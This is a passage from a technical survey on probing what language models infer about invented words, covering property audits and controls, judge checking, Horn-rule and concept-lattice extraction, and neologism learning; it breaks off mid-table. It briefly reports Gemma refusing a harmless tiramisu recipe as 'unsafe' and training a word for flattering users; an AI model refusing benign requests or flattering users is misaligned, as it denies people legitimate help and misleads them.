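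Splitting text into claims requires rules. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, turned "has a long neck" into two properties, "has neck" and "has long neck", and treated "its claws are sharp" and "has razor-sharp claws" as one. These rules change the number of properties, and therefore every percentage in the audit. Properties from the model's own descriptions need a separate score because the model has already generated them once and will probably accept them more often than properties from elsewhere.

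### Lists and other tasks can disagree

If a model had one stable set of properties for each word, different tasks should reveal the same set. The 2023 study tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. GPT-3 listed properties of each item, 580 different ones in total, and then answered a yes-or-no question about every combination of item and property. It also chose which of two items was more similar to a third, and rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. Groups of people did the same tasks, some in Dutch and others in English.

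The researchers used each task's results to place the 30 things in a space where similar things are close together, then measured how much of the variation in distances each pair of tasks shared. For people, the three pairs shared 96%, 84% and 72%. For GPT-3, the distances based on similarity ratings shared less than half of their variation with those from either of the other two tasks. Having models reason step by step made their results more like people's, but made only some models more consistent across tasks.

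GPT-3's property lists agreed with people's lists better after checking, with 89% of the variation shared. But checking also raised the number of accepted combinations from 786 to 7,845, or 45% of all 17,400. The 30 things were half tools and half animals, so a property that applies to only one group can be true of at most 15 of them. An acceptance rate of 45% therefore suggests that GPT-3 accepted combinations too readily.

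GPT-3 is an old model, and later ones may be more consistent, but the result still matters for how to report an audit. A researcher who observes the model answering "yes" to 18 of 20 questions about flat tails can report exactly that, but yes-or-no questions can't establish that the model thinks wugs have flat tails.

### Controls

An accepted property may have nothing to do with the definition in the prompt. Each control changes one feature of the test to rule out another explanation.

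| Control | What the researcher changes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | Leaves out "A wug is a beaver" | The model would say "yes" without the definition |
| Other nonce words | Replaces "wug" with several other invented words | The property comes from the word's spelling or earlier uses |
| Other order | Introduces the dax before the wug | The model prefers a position in the prompt |
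| Mismatched property | Introduces one invented property and asks about another | The model says "yes" to anything about a related thing |
| Negated question | Asks whether wugs lack flat tails | The model agrees with every question |
| Paraphrases | Asks the same question in other words | The answer depends on one phrasing |
| Human check | Has people grade a sample of the answers | The model used as a judge makes the errors |

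Generated nonce words can still resemble real ones, sometimes in another language. Sobotka and colleagues noticed that "cokol", one of their invented names, is close to "sokol", the Czech word for falcon. They also found comparisons of whole invented phrases unreliable. After the name "hodger", for example, a model may give "gruffres branely" a higher probability than "crambles peedly" just because "gruffres" is the more probable verb. They therefore put the same verb in the prompt and compared only "branely" with "peedly", which they had matched in token count. This largely removed the effect of the names. In an audit with ordinary words, the equivalent is to compare "a wug has a flat tail" with "a wug has a long tail".

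Scrambling the definition is a stricter test than leaving it out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 15 models descriptions such as "a small very thin pancake" and asked for the word ("crepe"). Shuffling the words of each description lowered performance by only 18%, so much of the models' success didn't depend on how the words fit together. If a model still accepts that a wug has a flat tail after reading the scrambled definition, an association between "beaver" and "flat tail" may be enough to explain the answer. Xu and colleagues also gave the models worked examples that paired each description with the wrong word. If accuracy had been the same with these, the models might have been learning only the format from the correct examples.

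A model may react to the word "not" in a negated question without working out what it applies to. Sadhu and colleagues built a test for this into DERELAB. Once a conclusion no longer holds, the program adds an irrelevant fact that sounds either negative or neutral. A model that changes its answer only after the negative-sounding facts is reacting to their wording.

Researchers can also paraphrase the text that introduces the word. In WUGNECTIVES, Brubaker and colleagues randomly chose "happened", "took place" or "occurred" as the verb in sentences about events.

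Whether to average over the wordings or pick the best one depends on the purpose. Rodriguez and colleagues tried several prompts for the "daxable" question and kept the one that worked best on average. That is sensible when testing whether a model can use category membership at all, but it would be misleading in an audit, because users choose their own words and the model may do worse with those.

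### Checking a model that acts as judge

A long list leads to thousands of answers, so researchers often have another model grade them. People should grade a sample first. For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen left out one human annotator at a time and compared that person and the model with the remaining annotators. The model agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as each person did. The sample had only 120 replies, too few to show much about rare kinds, such as a hedged guess that never states that the term is unknown.

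For the 2025 norms, Suresh and colleagues ran a much larger check, using models to decide which of about 8,200 properties apply to each of 786 things. They compared several models with people on 6,122 pairs of a thing and a property for which people's answers had been unanimous. Google's Flan-T5 XXL did best among the open models but accepted too many pairs as true. They therefore had GPT-4o check every pair that Flan-T5 accepted, and kept a pair only if both models agreed. This combination matched people's answers better than GPT-4o did alone.

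The number of properties per thing rose from about 20 to about 700. To test whether the additions were meaningful, the researchers found 1,424 cases in which the old and new lists gave conflicting similarities. For instance, an accordion was more similar to a geyser than to a flute under the old lists, but closer to the flute under the new ones. People's judgments matched the new lists in 86.2% of these cases.

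The additions therefore contain real information, but many of them could still be wrong. The researchers measured accuracy with a score called $d'$, which compares how often a judge accepts true properties (the hit rate $H$) with how often it accepts false ones (the false-alarm rate $F$):

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

They report a $d'$ above 3. A judge that accepts 84% of true properties and 2.3% of false ones has a $d'$ of 3. If 600 of the 8,200 properties apply to an accordion, this judge accepts about 505 of them, along with about 173 of the 7,600 that don't apply. About a quarter of the properties it accepts are wrong, despite the low false-alarm rate, because false properties far outnumber true ones. The score also covers only pairs on which people agreed, and a judge is likely to make more mistakes on the rest.

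### Checking the consequences

A model might accept that wugs have flat tails but ignore this when it is relevant. Researchers who teach models new facts have developed tests for this. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023) whether a model that learns that something is a TV show will also predict that people can watch it. Fine-tuning on the description had little effect on such predictions, helping only when the test sentence shared words with the description. Putting the description in the prompt helped in every setting they tried.

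Cohen, Biran and colleagues built a test called RippleEdits for knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to alter a single fact. If an edit makes someone the son of Johnny Depp, it should also make him a brother of Depp's daughter. For each of its 5,000 edits, the test checks both the facts that should change as a result and facts that should stay the same. The editing methods they tried didn't change the related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

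*TAXI*, by Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), applies the idea to categories. A model edited to classify a korat as a cat should also infer that it has claws. The edited models made such inferences more often than chance, but far less consistently than people. Rodriguez and colleagues object that RippleEdits and *TAXI* assume a change of category must directly affect the model's behaviour, whereas similarity affects it too. If a model doesn't attribute claws to the animal after the edit, the edit may have failed, or the model may have classified the animal as an unusual cat. Asking the same questions about a real but unusual cat would help distinguish these cases.

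The exceptions in DERELAB add consequences that a model should withdraw. DERELAB's program can also generate new conversations whenever older ones may have entered the training data. Sadhu and colleagues generated another 1,200 conversations from 20 random starting points to check that their results didn't depend on one particular set.

An audit can use this method by adding two questions for each accepted property. For the flat tail, the first question could be which animal might slap the water with its tail as a warning, and the answer should be the wug. The second should be unrelated to the definition, such as what gorillas eat. If adding the definition changes that answer, the definition is affecting more than it should.

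### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. The text is "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla." The list has 14 properties: four entailed, such as being a mammal, six defaults, such as building dams, and four unsupported. The researcher writes five wordings for each property and combines them with two pairs of nonce words and two orders of the sentences, which makes 20 questions. Another 20 ask about the negated property. A property counts as accepted if the model says "yes" to at least 15 of the ordinary questions and at most five of the negated ones. The unsupported properties come out as follows:

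| Unsupported property | "Yes" to the property | "Yes" to its negation | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is larger than most beavers | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Yes |
| Is endangered | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Has a white stripe | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | No |
| Lives only in Norway | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

Without the negated questions, the white stripe would have counted as accepted. The model answered "yes" both when asked whether wugs have one and when asked whether they don't, so its "yes" carries no information about stripes.

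The acceptance rate for unsupported properties is 2 of 4, or 50%, but four properties are a very small sample. The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n$ the number of properties and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

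| Class | Accepted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 4 of 4 | 100% | 51% to 100% |
| Default | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| Unsupported | 2 of 4 | 50% | 15% to 85% |

The three intervals overlap, so this audit can't establish that the model treats the classes differently. If the model accepted 100 of 200 unsupported properties, the interval would be about 7 points either side of 50%.

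Asking more questions about the same four properties doesn't solve the problem. The model answered 80 ordinary questions about them, but the 20 answers about endangered wugs mostly repeat one another. They make the verdict on that property more reliable and add nothing about other properties. Treating all 80 answers as separate results would therefore wrongly shrink an interval around 50% to between 39% and 61%. Any such interval is also valid only if the properties are a random sample of some larger set. If the researcher picked those most likely to fool the model, the result applies only to properties of that kind.

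### Properties missing from the list

An audit can't detect a property that nobody put on the list. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch more and count how many have a mark. Two lists of properties can serve as the two catches. If they have $n_1$ and $n_2$ entries and share $m$, the estimated total is

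$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one list has 60 properties, another has 50, and 30 are on both. The second list contains 30 of the first list's 60 entries, or half. If its 50 entries are also half of all the properties, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are missing from both.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a property on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Two lists from the same model are not independent, because both tend to contain what it produces most readily. Suppose there are really 200 properties, 40 obvious and 160 obscure:

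| | Obvious | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All properties | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| First list | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Second list | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| On both lists | 27 | 3 | 30 |

Within each group, the overlap is what chance would produce, and the totals are the same as before. The formula still gives 100, half the real number of properties, because the obvious properties inflate the overlap. The lists together miss 120 properties, rather than the 20 implied by the formula.

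Using different sources should reduce this error. A researcher could combine human norms for beavers, a list from another developer's model, and claims from stories that the audited model wrote about wugs. These sources will all still favour obvious properties, so the estimate is better read as a minimum. Rule extraction, which looks for properties that imply one another, has the same problem if it starts from the same list.

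There is no fixed total of unsupported properties to estimate. A wug could live only in Norway, only in Sweden, only on one particular farm, and so on. But a researcher can estimate how many of these properties a given model would mention when people ask it about wugs. To do so, the researcher should draw both lists from the model's answers to the kinds of request that users make.

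## Extracting rules and concept lattices by systematic querying

Rules can record how properties depend on one another, which an audit of single properties does not. Suppose a model accepts that wugs have flat tails and build dams. If a user adds that one wug has no tail, the model may or may not still predict that it builds dams, depending on whether it connects dams with tails or with beavers. A rule such as "if something is a beaver, it builds dams" would show which connection the model makes. A short list of rules may also describe a model's answers to all $2^{14}$ = 16,384 combinations of fourteen properties that can each be present or absent.

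A Horn rule has the form "if something has these properties, then it also has that one":

$$p_1 \land p_2 \land \dots \land p_k \rightarrow q$$

The properties on the left are the premise, and $q$ is the conclusion. "Beavers have flat tails and build dams" is two Horn rules with the same premise. "Birds fly or swim" is not a Horn rule, because it leaves open which of the two conclusions holds. The conclusion can also be a contradiction, written $\bot$, as in "nothing is both a beaver and a gorilla".

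### Learning rules from counterexamples

In 1992 Dana Angluin, Michael Frazier and Leonard Pitt published an algorithm that finds a set of Horn rules by asking a teacher two kinds of questions. In this section, the teacher is a language model.

- A membership query presents one combination of properties and asks whether it is possible. For example, could something be a beaver and swim, but not be a mammal and not have a flat tail?
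- An equivalence query presents all the rules found so far and asks whether they are correct. If they aren't, the teacher has to give a counterexample, which is a combination that the rules and the teacher judge differently.

The algorithm starts with no rules, so at first it allows everything. How it repairs the rules depends on the counterexample:

1. If the teacher rejects a combination that the rules allow, the rules are too weak. The algorithm goes through the existing rules and tries to shorten a premise by dropping the properties that the counterexample lacks. A membership query checks that the teacher also rejects the shortened premise on its own. If no premise can be shortened, the algorithm adds a rule that forbids the counterexample.
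2. If the teacher accepts a combination that the rules forbid, some rules are too strong. The algorithm deletes from their conclusions every property that the counterexample lacks.

Suppose the list of properties is "beaver", "mammal", "flat tail" and "swims", and the model's only rules are that beavers are mammals and have flat tails. The algorithm might proceed like this:

| Counterexample | Model's answer | Rule after the repair |
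|---|---|---|
| beaver, swims | Rejects | Nothing is a beaver and swims. |
| beaver, swims, mammal, flat tail | Accepts | A beaver that swims is a mammal and has a flat tail. |
| beaver, flat tail | Rejects | A beaver swims, is a mammal and has a flat tail. |
| beaver, mammal, flat tail | Accepts | A beaver is a mammal and has a flat tail. |

In the third row, the algorithm drops "swims" from the premise and tests the change with a membership query for something that is a beaver and has none of the other properties. The model rejects it, so the algorithm keeps the shorter premise. After the fourth repair, the rules are correct.

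For $n$ properties and $m$ rules, the algorithm needs $O(mn)$ equivalence queries and $O(m^2n)$ membership queries, meaning the numbers grow at most in proportion to these products. Every counterexample adds a rule, shortens a premise or shortens a conclusion, and each premise or conclusion can be shortened at most $n$ times. Each rejected counterexample leads to at most one membership query per existing rule. The proof in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) implies a maximum of $(2n+1)m$ equivalence queries and $(n+1)m^2$ membership queries, counting rules with the same premise as one. With 14 properties and 10 rules, that is 290 equivalence queries and 1,500 membership queries.

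### Replacing the equivalence query with a sample

A language model can answer a membership query, but it can't reliably determine whether a list of rules describes all its own answers. Checking the rules against every combination would require the exhaustive querying that the algorithm is meant to avoid, so researchers test them on random combinations instead. Any combination on which the rules and the model disagree serves as the counterexample, and if the test finds none, the algorithm stops.

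The size of the sample determines how far one can trust the result. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, replace the $i$-th equivalence query with

$$N_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(i + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right\rceil$$

random combinations. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of combinations on which the rules may be wrong, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk that they are wrong on more. If the rules are wrong on more than $\varepsilon$ of all combinations, the chance that $N$ random ones reveal no error is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The samples grow from round to round so that the risks of all rounds together stay below $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the first sample has 67 combinations and the tenth has 247. The guarantee is then that, with a probability of at least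 90%, the final rules are right about at least 95% of all combinations.

This guarantee can be nearly useless, because most random combinations of properties are absurd, such as being a beaver, a gorilla and a bird. If a model accepts only 1% of all combinations, the single rule "nothing is possible" is right about the other 99%. Borchmann and colleagues therefore also propose a stricter standard, under which the extracted rules must have the same consequences as the true ones for nearly every set of properties.

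Their experiment with a table of 101 zoo animals illustrates the problem. A program answered the queries from the table, so every answer was correct. A complete list for this table needs 141 rules. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, one run found 24 rules, six of them false, including the rule that every six-legged animal is hairy, venomous and able to fly. Yet the run's estimated precision, meaning the share of random combinations for which the rules lead only to correct conclusions, was 1.00. It was this high because hardly any random combination matches a real animal that could prove a rule wrong. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 raised the number of rules found to 95, but it also raised the number of queries from about 60,000 to 53 million.

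Sampling from plausible combinations makes better use of the queries. The guarantee then covers only combinations of that kind, so the researcher has to state how they drew the sample.

### What happens to "or"

Suppose a model accepts {bird, flies} and {bird, swims} but rejects {bird}, a bird that does neither. Its rule is "a bird flies or swims". No set of Horn rules can reproduce these three answers, because any Horn rule that excludes {bird} also excludes at least one of the accepted sets. "Birds fly" excludes {bird, swims}, "birds swim" excludes {bird, flies}, and "there are no birds" excludes both.

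The same thing happens with any two accepted combinations. If the properties they share satisfy a Horn rule's premise, then each combination satisfies it too. Both must therefore have the rule's conclusion, which means the conclusion is also shared. So Horn rules that accept two combinations always accept their overlap.

The Horn envelope is the strictest set of Horn rules that still accepts everything the model accepts. In the example, it leaves out the rule "a bird flies or swims" and so accepts {bird}, a bird that does neither. Someone reading the envelope would wrongly conclude that the model accepts such a bird too.

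The 1992 algorithm may never finish on such a model. It forbids {bird}, withdraws the rule after seeing the two accepted birds, then receives {bird} as a counterexample again and repeats the cycle. Blum and colleagues fixed this by making the algorithm store the accepted combinations. When the properties these combinations share are exactly a combination that the model rejects, no Horn rule can exclude it, so the algorithm stores an exception for it. In the example, the exception is "a bird flies or swims", which is the rule that the envelope loses. The algorithm returns only the Horn rules, but a researcher could keep the exceptions too. They become hard to read with a longer list of properties, since each has the form "a bird flies, or swims, or has a flat tail", continuing through the whole list.

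If there are $k$ such combinations, the maximum rises to $(2n+1)(m+k)$ equivalence queries and $(n+1)(m+k)^2$ membership queries. Since $k$ can grow exponentially with the number of properties, the method is practical only for models whose answers are nearly Horn. Blum and colleagues also proved that finding the envelope efficiently is at least as hard as efficiently learning arbitrary rules that contain "or", which is known to be hard.

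Default properties can also disappear from the rules, because a Horn rule allows no exceptions. A good model will answer yes when asked whether a beaver could lack a flat tail, and this one answer removes the rule "beavers have flat tails". If the researcher asks about a typical beaver, the rule can remain. The wording of the membership query therefore determines whether the rules include default properties or only those the model treats as entailed.

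### Rules about pronouns and jobs

Blum and colleagues tried their algorithm on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are masked language models that fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence. The blank was the first word of sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer."

The researchers described each person with 26 yes-or-no properties: five periods of birth, nine parts of the world, ten occupations and two genders. They counted a combination as accepted if the model's preferred pronoun matched the gender. The random samples contained only people with at most one value of each kind, so nobody was both a nurse and a priest. The researchers allowed 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries and ran each setting ten times per model.

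With 200 equivalence queries, five rules appeared in every run on all four models. Four exclude female priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers, and the fifth excludes male nurses. Few of the reliable rules involved a date or a place. An exception was the rule that male singers were born before 1875, which RoBERTa-large produced in seven of ten runs with 100 queries. A run took between one and just over two hours with 50 equivalence queries, and between 12 and 16 hours with 200.

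The rules are more absolute than the model's behaviour. For a nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934, one model gave "She" a probability of 0.79 and "He" 0.07. The rule "No nurse is a man" means only that "She" was more probable than "He" in the sentences tested. A model that samples its words would still sometimes write "He".

The study is also a weak test of whether the algorithm saves work. Including "unknown" as an option, there are 6 periods, 10 places and 11 occupations, which make 660 sentences. Running the model once on each would have revealed every answer that the rules summarise. The researchers had also picked the ten occupations because a simpler test had already shown a clear bias. The experiment shows that the algorithm can extract stable rules from a language model, but it would save work only with many more properties.

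### Concepts as pairs of objects and attributes

Formal concept analysis starts with a table of objects and attributes instead of a list of rules. A small one might look like this:

| | Swims | Flies | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Yes | No | No |
| Duck | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eagle | No | Yes | Yes |

A formal concept is a set of objects, the extent, together with a set of attributes, the intent. The intent must contain every attribute that all the objects share, and the extent must contain every object that has all those attributes. Ducks and eagles share flying and laying eggs, and beavers do neither, so this pair of sets is a concept. "Duck" with "flies" is not one, because eagles fly too. The table has four concepts:

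| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| Beaver, duck, eagle | (none) |
| Beaver, duck | Swims |
| Duck, eagle | Flies, lays eggs |
| Duck | Swims, flies, lays eggs |

Concepts with fewer objects have more attributes, and this orders them into a lattice. Any two concepts in a lattice have a meet, the largest concept contained in both, and a join, the smallest concept that contains both. The meet of the swimmers and the egg-layers is the concept with only the duck, and their join is the concept with all three animals. The duck and the eagle form a group even though nobody supplied the category "bird".

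The table also satisfies two Horn rules: whatever flies lays eggs, and whatever lays eggs flies. The four intents are exactly the combinations of the three attributes that obey both rules. The lattice therefore carries the same information as the Horn envelope and loses the same kind of rule. For example, every animal in the table swims or flies, but the lattice loses this rule because the intent of its top concept is empty.

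When nobody has a complete table, a procedure called attribute exploration can build one by questioning an expert. *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021) describes the steps:

1. Propose a rule that fits all the examples so far and doesn't follow from the rules already accepted.
2. The expert confirms the rule or names an object that breaks it.
3. Add the confirmed rule to the list or the object to the table, and continue until there are no rules left to propose.

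From the table above, the procedure could propose that everything that lays eggs also flies, and the expert would give the penguin as a counterexample. Borchmann and colleagues point out that such counterexamples are things that exist, whereas the 1992 algorithm also needs descriptions of things that don't exist, which are harder to come up with. However, the number of questions in this procedure can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

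*Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) uses a small language model as the expert on diseases and their features. The model receives retrieved text about each disease before it answers. Retrieval makes sense for collecting medical knowledge, but it makes the resulting rules depend on the retrieved texts as well as on what the model would infer unaided.

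### A table from a masked model's probabilities

Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, filled in the table without asking any yes-or-no questions. They used sentences with two blanks, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___." With "fly" in the second blank, a masked model assigns a probability to every animal name in the first, which gives a whole column of the table at once. Xiong and Staab did this with three wordings and took either the average or the highest probability. If $\hat{p}_{g,m}$ is the result for object $g$ and attribute $m$, the table contains a "yes" when

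$$\frac{\log \hat{p}_{g,m} - \min \log \hat{p}}{\max \log \hat{p} - \min \log \hat{p}} > \alpha$$

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the whole table. The best threshold $\alpha$ was about 0.6.

The method finds groups that people didn't define in advance, although people still chose the objects, the attributes and the wordings. In a table of regions and their official languages, for example, it found a group of places that use both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium.

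Xiong and Staab checked the tables against reference data for 165 regions, 354 animals and 122 diseases. On regions, BERT-base ranked a correct answer first in up to 75% of cases. They also measured how well the probabilities assign objects to concepts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of assignments that are correct with the share of correct assignments found. A perfect score is 1. The best scores were 0.71 for regions and 0.65 for animals. Ordinary BERT models failed on diseases, but BioBERT, trained on biomedical text, reached 0.61.

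The result for animals is less impressive than it looks, because about 40% of the animal–behaviour pairs in the reference data are true and answering "yes" to every pair would give an F1 score of 0.57. This comparison is rough because the paper scores concepts, which can combine several behaviours. Only 2.6% of the region–language pairs are true, so always answering "yes" can't explain the score for regions.

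The paper also argues that filling in blanks during training teaches a model such a table. Its proof shows that counting how often objects and attributes occur together would recover the true table from enough sentences, if each sentence stated one true pair. Real text contains jokes, errors and denials, and BERT doesn't learn by counting pairs, so the proof makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it for an actual model.

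### The lattice representation hypothesis

Masked models are no longer the usual kind. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, extends the idea to models that predict the next token, and looks for the table in their internal vectors. The hypothesis is that each attribute corresponds to a direction $\mathbf{d}_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and that an object with the vector $\mathbf{v}_g$ has the attribute if

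$$\mathbf{v}_g \cdot \mathbf{d}_m \ge \tau_m$$

Each attribute then divides the space in two. A concept with several attributes is the region where all of them hold, so adding an attribute makes the region smaller, just as a larger intent goes with a smaller extent.

The paper proves that such directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. But any yes-or-no table produces one, even a table filled in at random, so the proof is not evidence that a model organises its knowledge this way. To find evidence, we have to check whether the table is accurate and whether the resulting order matches known categories.

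Xiong tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, with words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition from the dictionary database WordNet. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and labelled which objects have them. Xiong used part of these labels to find the direction that best separates objects with an attribute from those without it. The F1 score for recovering the table was 78% to 83% for animals, plants and food, and 70% to 75% for events and cognition. Random directions scored 45% to 50%. The vectors therefore contain much of the information in the table GPT-4o filled in.

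The evidence for the order is more mixed. Xiong predicted that category A includes category B if B scores highly on A's strong attributes. For animals, these predictions matched WordNet's hierarchy with F1 scores of 72% to 77%. For plants in Mistral, the F1 score was 57%, below the 61% of a simpler baseline.

The meets seem to reflect resemblance more than set membership. The meet of "horse" and "zebra" should contain only animals that are both, but the highest-ranked terms were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which refers to a zebra. The paper counts these terms as refinements of the two categories, although a search for words close to "horse" could produce the same list.

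### Using the methods on a wug

None of these experiments with language models used nonce words. Blum and colleagues tested familiar occupations, and both lattice papers used established names and categories. Their results therefore can't show whether a model applies the same rules to an unfamiliar word.

These methods could be adapted to invented words. For rule extraction, a researcher could put "A wug is a beaver" before every membership query, add "is a wug" to the list of properties and check whether the rules for wugs match those for beavers. For the masked models, "wug" would have to be in the text and the attribute in the blank, because a model can't assign a probability to a word that isn't in its vocabulary. For the 2026 method, the researcher could learn the directions from known animals and apply them to the vector for "wug" where the word appears after its definition.

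The masked-model method rescales the table so that its highest value is always 1, which means at least one cell will be a "yes" whatever the probabilities are. A table of invented animals about which the model has no information would therefore still produce concepts. Including known animals in the same table, and running it once without the definitions, would help reveal this problem.

Inconsistent answers are a more general problem. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (2019) states the usual assumption of attribute exploration, that the expert's answers always agree with the subject matter. BERT gives the same answer whenever it receives the same sentence, but a chatbot may not, and models often change their answers when the wording changes. A single mistaken "yes" can remove a correct rule. If a model wrongly accepts 1% of the combinations that break one of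 its rules, the chance that the rule survives 300 such combinations is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A larger sample strengthens the guarantee if the teacher is consistent, but makes losing correct rules more likely if it is not. Once a correct rule is lost, the algorithm can add only narrower rules, such as "beavers that swim have flat tails", which wrongly suggest that swimming matters.

Asking each question in several wordings and taking the majority answer reduces this risk but multiplies the number of queries. Another option is to treat each wording as a separate expert, since *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts* (2022) covers experts who disagree. The 2019 paper also allows the expert to answer "unknown". That would suit questions about wugs, because if a model has to say whether wugs live only in Norway, either answer will add a rule.

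One wrong cell in the table can change the rules in a lattice. If the threshold is slightly too low and the table wrongly marks beavers as laying eggs, the rule "everything lays eggs" replaces "whatever lays eggs flies".

Like an audit, both methods miss any property that isn't on the list. Without "swims", the duck and the eagle in the small table would be indistinguishable. Adding the right property can also recover a lost rule. If a researcher adds "flies or swims" as a single property, "a bird flies or swims" becomes an ordinary Horn rule with one conclusion, and the envelope no longer admits {bird}. But the researcher has to suspect the rule already to know which property to add.

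## Asking the model what a new word means and testing its answer

Researchers can ask an open question, such as "What does 'wug' mean?", without listing candidate properties. But in the running example, the model can answer by repeating the prompt's statement that a wug is a beaver. To test whether a model can describe how a word changes its behaviour, researchers need a word that has this effect but isn't described anywhere in the model's input. Neologism learning produces such words.

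The method comes from the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, which argues that human words poorly fit the categories that models learn. For example, researchers found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which they called the "sentiment neuron". According to the paper, a new name would have been a useful reminder that the model's category probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

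One of the paper's experiments used a model's own preferences to define a new word. Google's Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often its lowest-scoring answers. The word had a modest effect on the scores, which averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" and 3.2 for "extremely not".

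### Training a single word

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or answering in one sentence, on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with about 4 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they did the following:

1. Add a new token to the vocabulary and a new column to the embedding matrix. The column starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, which was "accurate" for the three behaviours that concern length and "single" for the other four.
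2. Take 700 questions and add a request such as "Give me a blick answer" to each, where "blick" stands for the new token.
3. Have a stronger model write answers that show the behaviour, which gives 2,100 examples, and pair each with an ordinary answer.
4. Adjust the new column by gradient descent until the model favours the answers that show the behaviour. All the model's other numbers stay fixed.

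None of the examples explains what "blick" means. If $E_c$ is the new column, $x$ a question with the request, $y^+$ an answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ an ordinary answer, the objective is

$$\min_{E_c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y^+, y^-)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that is lower when the model does better. The simplest loss depends only on the probability of $y^+$. Hewitt and colleagues got better results with a loss called APO-up, which also uses the ordinary answer and compares the model with its state before training. Let $\Delta^+$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of $y^+$, and $\Delta^-$ the same amount for $y^-$. Then

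$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta^+\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how much a given change counts. This is the version in Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, a small replication. The formula that Hewitt and colleagues print adds the original model's preference instead of subtracting it, which is probably a misprint.

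The first term rewards the model for widening the gap between the two answers. On its own, it would also reward making both answers less probable, as long as the ordinary one fell further. The second term prevents this. With $\beta = 0.2$, the loss starts at 1.39. If training raises the log-probability of $y^+$ by 10 and lowers that of $y^-$ by 5, the loss falls to 0.18. If training lowers the log-probability of $y^+$ by 5 and that of $y^-$ by 20, the gap widens by the same 15, but the loss only falls to 1.36.

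### Asking for a description

In self-verbalization, a model describes in ordinary language what a learned word means. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and also gave it a questionnaire. Its four questions, each in three wordings, asked for synonyms, a description of the answers, their tone, and an instruction that would produce them. The researchers supplied the first words of each reply so that Gemma would describe the word. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then condensed the twelve replies into one instruction.

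Some replies were strikingly good. Gemma had learned one kind of answer from examples that were wrong, and it wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Models can sometimes name a behaviour they learned in fine-tuning, but here training had changed only one vector.

Other replies about the same word were useless. In one, Gemma proposed answering every question with a random word from a list that included "banana" and "bicycle". In another, it described a philosophical chatbot called Zenith that writes 500 to 700 words at a time. When asked about the word for single-sentence answers, it said the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". A model can describe entermolecule chemistry just as fluently, so a confident description is not evidence that the model has reported anything about the word.

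### Plug-in evaluation

Plug-in evaluation tests a description by using it. The researcher replaces the learned word in the prompt with the description, then measures whether the model behaves the same way. Hewitt and colleagues did this on 100 new questions and reported how much of the gap between ordinary behaviour and the training examples each version closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{training score} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

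For instance, "like" made up 0.3% of the words in Gemma's ordinary answers and 9.0% of those in the training examples for frequent use of "like". The learned word raised the share in Gemma's answers to 9.3%, closing 103% of the gap. The description raised it to 3.1%, closing 32%.

| Behaviour | Learned word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
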